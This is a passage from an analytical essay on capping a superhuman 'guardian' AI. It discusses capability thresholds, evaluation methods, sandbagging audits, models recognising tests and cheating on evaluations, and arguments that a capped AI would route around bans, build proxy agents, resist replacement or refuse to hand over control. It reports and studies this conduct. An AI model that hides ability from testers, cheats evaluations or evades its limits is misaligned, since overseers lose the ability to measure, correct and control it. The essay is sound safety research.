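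A feedback cap also has to cover everyone who shares improvements. Suppose a guardian and a laboratory each have an R of 0.6 alone, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5. Burtsev's formula for networks gives the pair a combined R of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, although each would pass an inspection separately. Nobody can carry out such an inspection yet because, according to the paper, no direct measurements establish the values of *a*, χ or σ. The paper's scenarios use values chosen to illustrate different kinds of growth.

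Level, rate and feedback each leave something out. A cap on level addresses the danger most directly, because how fast a system improved doesn't matter if it is still too weak to do harm. Rate and feedback are more useful as warnings that the level may soon change.

### Developers' thresholds for AI research

AI companies already use thresholds of this kind to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what they could do in 2024. At this level the model needs stronger security controls.

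A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), at a pace the company could sustain for several months. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

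OpenAI calls the sign based on speed a lagging indicator. Three months at four weeks per generation is about three generations, so by the time the company had confirmed the pace, its models would have improved by about three jumps the size of the one from o1 to o3. That would be far too late for a guardian AI, because its makers want to prevent the first jump.

The research-agent threshold should give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for "superhuman", although AI systems already outperform people at some narrow tasks. The critique adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI alone decided whether the model had crossed that line. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported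 in August that the company was revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at a sustained twofold acceleration, or two years of progress in one. A company whose research ran three times as fast as before would exceed that threshold but not OpenAI's, which is fivefold.

Such an acceleration is hard to measure. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the work that Claude led doesn't translate directly into speed. If it were a share of working time, tasks had to be done one after another, and Claude did its part instantly, projects would take 74 per cent as long and the pace would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the working time, and to quintuple it, 80 per cent. The comparison with 2024 also gets harder every year, as fewer researchers remember how long anything took without AI.

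Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a legal limit on the speed of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams, these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

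A waiting period restricts an operation to limit a rate, and Burtsev's model gives some idea of how well this might work. When research is very fast, small gains multiply by R about once per feedback delay, which is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, gains would grow fourfold in a year. Adding a 90-day wait would reduce this to about 2.5-fold, and a 14-day wait to about 3.6-fold. Either wait would give people more time to inspect each model, but neither would lower R.

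### Measuring a superhuman system

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a guardian AI's would probably be far longer. The scale is based on how long a task takes a skilled person, which is expensive to measure when the task takes a year and impossible when no person could finish it. Fixed tests also have a ceiling. If two guardians both find all 100 staged projects, the drill can't show which is more capable, and a limit above 100 would be meaningless.

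The makers could set the cap within the range that people can measure, but a guardian capped there might be too weak to stop its rivals. They could also look for a scale that continues past human ability.

One possible measure, used by Burtsev, is the logarithm of how many times cheaper it becomes to complete a fixed set of tasks equally well. If a task that cost £100 now costs £10, capability has risen by ln 10, or about 2.3. This measure can distinguish two systems that both get everything right. It is less helpful when a system can do something new, because there is no earlier cost to compare.

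Another approach is to cap computing power. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations in total for any AI output and 10²⁰ operations per second. Inspectors can count operations no matter how intelligent the system is. But the essay describes computing as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and predicts that better algorithms will weaken the limits. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a system could do with 10²⁷ operations what would have taken 32 times as many at the start.

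OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in data it hasn't seen. The company reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, its internal code. If the logarithm is natural, that score is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 (e⁰·⁹⁹) equally likely options each time. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can monitor AI systems well enough.

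Such a limit is attractive because nobody has to list the dangerous abilities in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of the measures people need. He also quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A limit of 0.72 would be safe only if the first ability that people can't handle appears below 0.72, and people would find out whether it does by training models down to that limit. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either, and as models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

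A guardian with frozen weights could also improve without its perplexity falling. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly increases what the model can do, but Pachocki says it doesn't lower perplexity. The same is presumably true of tools and rewritten scaffolds, because testers measure perplexity on the underlying model. A guardian could therefore go from finding 60 hidden projects to 90 with its perplexity unchanged. Used alone, a perplexity cap would miss much the same improvements as a hash check on the weights.

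### A limit that moves with the strongest rival

Comparing a guardian with its rivals avoids some of this trouble, because testers can set two AI systems against each other without knowing how either compares with a person. It would also address Chalmers's point that a guardian with a frozen level eventually falls behind. Instead of a fixed *L*, the makers would require

C(guardian) < C(strongest rival) + *m*,

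where *m* is the lead they think the guardian needs.

Suppose the strongest rival is at 50 and gains 10 points a year, *m* is 20, and the makers believe they couldn't correct a system above 100. The guardian's limit starts at 70 and reaches 100 after three years and 120 after five. If the makers had fixed the limit at 100, they could still correct the guardian, but its possible lead would shrink from 50 points at the start to 20, the minimum it needs, after three years and to zero after five. The relative limit protects the lead, but it lets whoever is building the rival, rather than the makers, control how capable the guardian becomes.

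The relative limit loosens when the guardian fails to contain its rivals. If the guardian holds every rival at 50, its own limit stays at 70, but if it lets one grow, its limit rises too. The makers may also depend on the guardian for estimates of the rivals' strength, since finding hidden projects is its job, and an estimate 15 points too high would give it another 15 points of room.

The guardian can also breach its limit by doing its job. If it shuts down a rival at 50 and the next strongest is at 20, its limit drops from 70 to 40, which would put a guardian at 65 in breach. The makers could avoid this by never lowering the limit, but then one brief scare about a powerful rival would raise it permanently.

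OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models. Similarly, InfoCom reports that under one of Amodei's proposals, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

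A limit of this kind rises when people get better at overseeing AI, not when a rival makes progress. This is much better for correcting the guardian, but the guardian could lose its lead while its makers wait for better monitoring. The problem is smaller in the setting OpenAI and Amodei have in mind, where all developers would face the same limits, but a guardian's most important rivals are the ones that ignore those limits.

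The makers could cap the guardian at the rival's level plus 20 or at a fixed 100, whichever is lower. The guardian could then keep its full lead until the rival reached 80. After that, somebody would have to choose between a guardian that might lose and one that people might not be able to correct, and it would be sensible to decide in advance who will make that choice.

### Rice's theorem and proofs

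All of these thresholds rely on testing. Proving from a guardian's code that it can't exceed its limit would be much more reassuring, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a general method for doing this. Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question is about what a program computes, rather than how it is written, and the answer is not the same for all programs, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

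Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever print the design of a better AI. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints such a design. The new program prints the design if and only if P stops, so the checker could determine whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

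The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether two files are identical. This is one reason a process ban on changing the weights is easier to verify than a capability threshold. What a guardian could do with unlimited running time depends on what it computes, so no checker can determine it for every possible design, and the makers have to rely on testing instead.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed test with a time limit. Testers could in principle compute C(*s*) exactly by trying every elicitation in *E*. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens, so they will only try a tiny sample.

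The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs, but the makers can choose which program to build. They can build one that is easy to prove things about, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject every design that gets that result. They would reject some safe designs, but they wouldn't approve an unsafe one if the checker's proofs were sound.

If the guardian may report only a location and a danger rating, and there are a million possible locations and five ratings, each report carries at most log₂(5,000,000) bits, or about 22. Engineers could prove this by examining the small program that sends the reports, without understanding the neural network behind it. The proof would hold however intelligent the guardian became. But the limit would apply only to that channel, and Goertzel's guardian also controls a huge force of robots.

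## Testing a system that may hide or inflate its ability

The makers of a guardian AI can't prove from its code that it is below a capability threshold, so they have to judge from test scores. They need an upper bound on the guardian's capability, but tests give only lower bounds. A valid high score proves that the guardian is over the threshold, but a low score doesn't prove that it is under, because the testers may not have brought out all of its ability.

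Running more tests doesn't fix this. Suppose the guardian tries 300 times to break into a well-protected computer and fails every time. A system with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the guardian's chance is below 1 per cent. But that conclusion applies only to the prompts, tools and level of effort in those tests. If the guardian wasn't trying, even 300,000 failures wouldn't show what it could do if it tried.

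A score can also be too high. Leaving luck aside, we can write it as

score = C(*s*) − *u* − *h* + *i*

where C(*s*) is the system's real capability, *u* is ability that the testers failed to bring out, *h* is ability that the system held back, and *i* is what it gained by cheating. A guardian that scores 60 might have a capability of 60. It might also have a capability of 85, with *u* = 10 and *h* = 15, or of 45, with *i* = 15. The testers have one equation and four unknowns, so they need separate evidence about *u*, *h* and *i*.

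Even when a system hides nothing, *u* can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that AISI may underestimate what models can do at their best, because it often can't train them further, doesn't let them use as much computing as they could, and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit the task. AISI has since found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

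### Five models and a blinded team

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied how well testers can detect it. A red team prepared five language models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were honest, though the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers, without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

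The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, whereas coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. The team caught one sandbagger, Oak, but it suspected all three honest models and cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models, or train them further on chosen examples. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team correctly changed its verdict. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it wrongly changed its verdict on Oak, which hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on one of those puzzles. In the end, the team was right about two of the five models.

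One of the honest models the team never cleared was made by copying the small comparison model and adding layers that did nothing. The team expected all five models to be more capable than the small one, and it took this copy's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

The table below shows how the main methods performed, including tests the researchers ran after the game. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern, such as a sign of deception, in the numbers inside a network.

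| Method | On the two sandbaggers | On honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious from Cedar, some signs from Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak | Similar gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Probes for deception | Right about Cedar, no use on Oak | False alarms, some of them from double negatives |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Large gains for both | Gains of about 10 points on some tasks |
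| Training on a different task | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | Some gains |

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers try to remove any sandbagging by training the model on the task they are testing. Training works less well for detecting sandbagging, because honest models improve too. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that the institute still wants to detect sandbagging because a model that sandbags may be deceiving people in other ways.

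For a capability cap, though, removal is the more useful of the two, because the cap applies to the best score under any permitted elicitation. If the permitted set includes this kind of training, and training raises an honest guardian's score from 50 to 60, the makers learn that its capability was at least 60 all along. The same gain would be a false alarm in a test for sandbagging.

However, the training can overshoot. It raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 per cent after training on one successful game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves. Testers who counted this as skill at tic-tac-toe would have reduced *h* by increasing *i*.

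It is also hard to know how much to infer from models that people built to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to elicit than one that sandbags because of its own goals. The password model may also be harder to catch, since it follows a trained habit and doesn't need to write out a plan that testers could read. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. With only two sandbaggers, a method that works on half of all sandbaggers would still work on both of these one time in four.

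### Sandbagging without instructions

Models have shown little sign so far of sandbagging unless someone tells or trains them to. AISI used an automated monitor to check over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

If the monitor catches every case and finds none in 2,700 transcripts, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/2,700, or 0.11 per cent. If it catches only one case in ten, the upper limit rises to 1.1 per cent. The transcripts give no limit on any kind of sandbagging that the monitor can't catch, and AISI accepts that such cases may exist. The trends report also covers only models released up to October 2025.

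By 2025, researchers had shown that a model could sandbag on request, doing badly on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to aim for a particular score on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. This suggests that the skill needed for sandbagging grows along with the abilities a cap is meant to limit, though it doesn't show whether a model would sandbag without being told to.

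Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect on difficult tasks. AISI found that monitors reading a small model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder, while probes remained accurate. With a larger model and a more complex task involving tools, both became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can't easily distinguish these from deliberate ones.

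*Propensities Please* (2026) gives a more basic reason: sandbagging means performing below an ability that may be unknown. Its experiment counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second AI, reading the full transcript, concludes that the model meant to get it wrong. This depends on the transcript revealing the model's intention. If a guardian writes nothing incriminating, scores 60 and has never scored higher, the testers have nothing to compare the 60 with.

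### Recognising a test

To hide an ability only during tests, a system has to recognise when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

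Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose the best questions for each model separately. The resulting scores are still lower bounds, because other questions might have produced higher ones.

A guardian would have an advantage that these models lacked. To stage 100 hidden projects, somebody has to rent buildings, buy chips and invent companies. A system with access to worldwide surveillance, built to detect this kind of activity, might well identify who was paying for it.

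Developers usually report only how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. These figures probably aren't comparable, and neither measures how often a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

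Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed how safely it behaved, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

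Much of this work is about whether models behave better when they think somebody is watching. The makers of a capped guardian need to know whether it tries less hard when it thinks it is being watched, and there is less evidence on that.

### Scores that are too high

A model can also raise its score by cheating. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 got around BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, by using the same reasoning ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

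In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The tests were cyber tasks in which a model must find text hidden in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's monitor can miss cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often.

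Asking the models didn't help much, because they didn't reliably admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published scores, and it believes no successful cheating has inflated those scores. It expects such checks to become less effective as models improve.

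METR (2026) found that how it counted cheating could determine the whole result. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the testers discard those tasks, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50 per cent success rate that METR used for Sol's time horizon.

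The table below shows METR's three estimates for Sol and how each would compare with an imagined cap of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Broken |

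Sol would have stayed within the cap according to the first estimate and exceeded it according to the other two. Agreeing on a treatment in advance wouldn't have settled whether Sol complied, since 24 hours falls inside both intervals. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

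Counting cheating as failure keeps the estimate closest to what the model showed it could do without cheating. But a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly, so this scoring method can pass a system that is over the limit. Evaluators can close the loophole and run the task again, though the model may find another.

A guardian's makers should also keep its cheating attempts as evidence. If the guardian got 100 on the drill by breaking into the computer that held the answers, it has shown that it can break into that computer, not that it can find hidden projects. Breaking in may be an ability the makers wanted to cap. An inflated score is also dangerous because a guardian has to be strong enough to stop its rivals. If its real score was 40, the makers might put a system in charge that can't do the job.

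METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says, they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### Who supplies the numbers

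Although the outside test failed, METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the judgment depended more heavily on the company whose model was being tested.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

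Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the research that Claude leads depends even more directly on the party being measured, because the company's own models made the ratings. Suppose the rater spots every task that Claude led but wrongly counts a tenth of the tasks that people led. A true share of 18 per cent would then come out as 18 + 8.2, or about 26 per cent. People could measure this error by rating a sample of tasks themselves. The error would be harder to correct if the company changed raters with each new model, because part of any rise might come from the new rater.

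Claude has no obvious stake in a particular number in these ratings, but a capped guardian might. If its makers used it or a closely related model to grade the drill because nobody else could follow its work, a grading error could let it exceed the cap unnoticed.

### Testing a system better than its testers

Training on the task worked best in the audit, but the correct examples came from a stronger model, which won't be available when the guardian is itself the strongest system. AISI also notes that such training may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate. Training by reward needs only someone who can recognise success, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that it can fail on models built to resist it. Training on demonstrations recovered the ability in those models, in one case with demonstrations from a smaller model.

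This gives the makers some hope, since they will always have smaller models. They can also supply solved cases for the drill, because they are the ones who hid the projects. They can't supply solved cases for a skill that no person or model has shown even in part, such as designing a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of. So this remedy still partly works, and it works best for abilities that people already understand.

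Testers don't need to be good at the task to use evidence from inside the model. The probes in the audit were right about Cedar, and the blue team might have done better if it had trusted them. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Makers who could do this reliably wouldn't need to build a drill that a guardian couldn't recognise.

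People would still need a way to check that the method was working. The blue team checked its probes by telling models to sandbag and seeing whether the probes responded. This is a good check on a guardian only if sandbagging on request looks much the same inside the network as sandbagging for some other reason. That would be hard to confirm in a system whose reasoning people couldn't follow, so I expect this evidence to weaken as the gap in ability grows.

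Using independent testers removes a conflict of interest, however capable the guardian is. But independent testers may still lack skill or access. The blue team in the audit had every reason to find the sandbaggers and still cleared Cedar. The more promising methods, training and probes, need deeper access to a model than outside testers often get.

The makers can also compare the guardian's test scores with its record at work. If it finds 60 per cent of staged projects but later turns out to have found 90 per cent of the real ones, it was probably holding back in the tests. This check works even if the testers are less capable than the guardian. However, it can reveal only abilities that the guardian has already used, so it would come too late for one that causes harm the first time.

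Bringing out a system's full ability is also risky. To find out what models can do, AISI ran a cyber test with internet access and without the developers' safety filters. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in the test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The makers of a guardian could avoid this by testing it in a sealed copy of the world, but the less realistic the copy, the more easily the guardian could recognise it as a copy.

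Safety margins work fairly well against bad luck and poor elicitation, because testers can estimate both from experience. But the margin in the earlier example included only 10 points for better elicitation, and Oak was hiding 13. A larger margin would have covered Oak, but no margin is large enough for a system that can choose its own score. A guardian with a real capability of 95 could score 50 and pass. How far its makers can trust a low score therefore depends on whether the guardian has a reason to hide what it can do.

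## Whether a capped system would look for ways around its limit

A guardian AI has a reason to exceed its cap if it would achieve its goals better above the limit than below it. This can lead it to look for loopholes in a process ban or to deliberately underperform on a capability test. Suppose a guardian's only goal is to stop real rival projects. It can find 90 in 100, but its makers will weaken it if it scores above 80 on a yearly drill with staged projects. Missing staged projects doesn't hurt its goal, so it can deliberately score 75 and keep its full ability to find real ones. Under a process ban, it could score as high as it liked, but it would gain by improving itself through an operation its makers forgot to list.

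A cap can also fail when the guardian has no reason to exceed it. Notes that build up during normal work can add ability, and tests with poor prompts can underestimate it. These failures usually stay fixed. Deleting the notes removes the extra ability, and writing better prompts raises the test score to match the real ability. But when a system has a reason to exceed the limit, the extra ability may return by another route after each repair.

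Researchers have seen few signs of unprompted sandbagging so far, so the case that a future guardian would have a motive rests mainly on arguments about goals.

### Omohundro's argument

The best-known of these arguments is in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, such as a robot that plays chess. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for such changes. A system with almost any other goal would have the same reason.

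The benefit of an upgrade is larger for a system that expects to run for a long time. Suppose a guardian finds 60 projects a year and could raise this by 10 per cent, to 66, by spending a year on an upgrade and finding none during that year. Over Goertzel's 200 years, it would find 199 × 66 = 13,134 projects with the upgrade and 200 × 60 = 12,000 without it.

Omohundro doubts that makers could stop a system from improving itself. If they kept it away from its own machine code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a "revulsion" to changing its source code, it might build proxy agents to do the computations it couldn't do itself. It might also add a layer of software on top of the original program and change only that layer. For a guardian, the proxy agents would be successors and the extra layer would be part of the scaffold. Omohundro considers it hopeless to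 block every such workaround and would rather make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

However, both of his workarounds get past a revulsion to an operation, editing source code. Goertzel's first wording gives the Nanny an inhibition against a result, the rapid growth of its general intelligence. If the Nanny counts that growth as bad however it comes about, building a proxy agent to achieve it doesn't help. Omohundro's argument assumes that greater ability serves the system's goals, but a goal can include a limit on ability. The makers would still have to express that limit accurately.

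### The nearest route left open

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this is difficult. Suppose a system ranks X as its best option, and its makers add a penalty P that they think covers everything like X. The system may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

The table below applies this to a guardian that wants to find as many projects as possible. Each penalty is worth 50 projects.

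| Option | No penalty | Penalty on retraining | Penalties on retraining and successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Retrain itself | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Build a second AI | 88 | 88 | 38 |
| Pay a company to run better tools for it | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The guardian first chooses to retrain itself, then to build a second AI, then to pay the company. After two penalties, it still gets 25 of the 30 extra projects it wanted. Larger penalties wouldn't change this, because the guardian avoids them altogether.

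Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem should keep coming back. The system has to search for options that meet some criterion, the range of options has to be too complicated for people to list, and the system must lack a complete account of what its makers value. In noughts and crosses, a player can't get around a ban on the centre square, because there are only nine squares and no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre. A guardian that plans its own actions in the real world would probably meet all three conditions.

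A system could look for ways around its cap without being hostile to it. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. Likewise, if a guardian kept pursuing the ability that its cap denies it, it could use one loophole after another without ever aiming to defeat its makers.

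Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. A process ban in this form might let the guardian run its approved model, read reports and keep approved kinds of notes, and would forbid everything else. The guardian would then not be allowed to pay a company for better tools, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But the guardian would have to wait for permission whenever a rival did something that required an unlisted response. A broad item on the list, such as "run programs", could also reopen most of the loopholes.

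### A guardian without peers

Goertzel thinks Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to the Nanny. He considers it a mainly evolutionary argument about AI systems that compete for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and its goals would include staying that way for 200 years. The argument would apply only if somebody sneaked a comparable AI past the Nanny's defences, or if the Nanny met aliens.

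This is a reasonable reply to one part of Omohundro's talk, in which competitors exploit an agent's irrational behaviour and so push it to become more rational. But the chess robot would benefit from better algorithms even without competitors. Omohundro also expects a self-improving system to remove weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet.

Goertzel's reply even strengthens the case for a motive, because greater ability would directly help the Nanny stay superior for 200 years. If its cap is 70 and a hidden rival reaches 75, the Nanny can't both obey the cap and stay ahead, and Goertzel doesn't specify which goal should take priority. His exception for rivals that slip through applies when the Nanny would gain most from breaking its cap.

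People already face a similar pressure. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting on AI safety where one proposal was to treat the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone would be better off if nobody started, but each company or country would do better by starting, mostly because it doesn't want someone else to do so. Some attendees rejected this description. In a footnote, Salib suggests that AI development may instead be a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back if the other side does too. A guardian in a stag hunt would keep its cap while it trusted that it had no serious rivals, but might break it if it merely suspected that it had one.

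### Salib's argument from fear

Salib agrees that an AI would achieve its goals better if it were more capable, but he argues that it would often have good reason not to improve itself. The improved version might have different goals and be powerful enough to get its way. When he writes that an AI "fears" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.

Omohundro expects systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals would be very bad by its current goals. Salib thinks this caution would usually stop them, because an AI would find it about as hard to control a more capable AI as people do.

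Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the problem by giving its successor a copy of its own objective, because training can instil a goal that only resembles the objective. He imagines an AI that people trained to make paperclips but that came to value bending metal. It trains a second AI on the same objective. The second discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting, so the first AI gets more paperclips but less of the bending it values. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys.

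Undoing a bad upgrade might not be possible either. Salib points out that a successor with new goals would want to keep them. (A guardian's makers could restore their sealed copy of the original, if they still had enough control over the system to do it.)

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, making the improvement, and ensuring that the improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of control. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

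This argument applies poorly to a guardian. Salib warns that if people directly build superhuman AI, it will probably solve the control problem before they do. It could then safely build stronger versions that kept its goals, whether or not people wanted those goals. Goertzel's Nanny starts somewhat above the human level, so the fear that a stronger version would not keep its goals may not restrain it.

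The fear is also weakest for the improvements that a process ban is most likely to miss. Salib's reasoning applies most clearly to retraining, which can change a system's goals. He considers faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk improvement, though he thinks a large enough speedup might produce new goals. Notes and tools don't change the weights, so a guardian would probably have less to fear from them than from retraining.

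Rivals weaken the fear further. Suppose a guardian can stop 60 projects a year as it is, or 90 after an upgrade, but there is a probability *q* that the upgrade changes its goals and it stops none. The upgrade is worth the risk if

90(1 − *q*) > 60,

which means *q* < 1/3. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will disable the guardian unless it upgrades. It can then expect to stop only 30 projects without the upgrade, so the upgrade is worth the risk whenever *q* < 2/3. The threat from the rival doubles the risk that the guardian should accept.

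Fear of more capable systems might also make a guardian harder to correct. Salib suggests that AI systems could try to stop people from improving AI by corrupting people's data or adding bugs to their code. A guardian with this fear might keep its own cap but sabotage engineers' attempts to replace it, or refuse to hand over control to the more intelligent AI after 200 years.

There is little evidence yet of the reluctance Salib predicts. When Conitzer asked an AI to train a small language model and then improve it, the AI did both without further help. But the resulting model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so it posed no threat to that AI. Claude's share of Anthropic's research is more relevant, since some of that work helps build stronger models. However, people direct that work, and Salib's argument is about systems that pursue their own goals.

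### Gans's model

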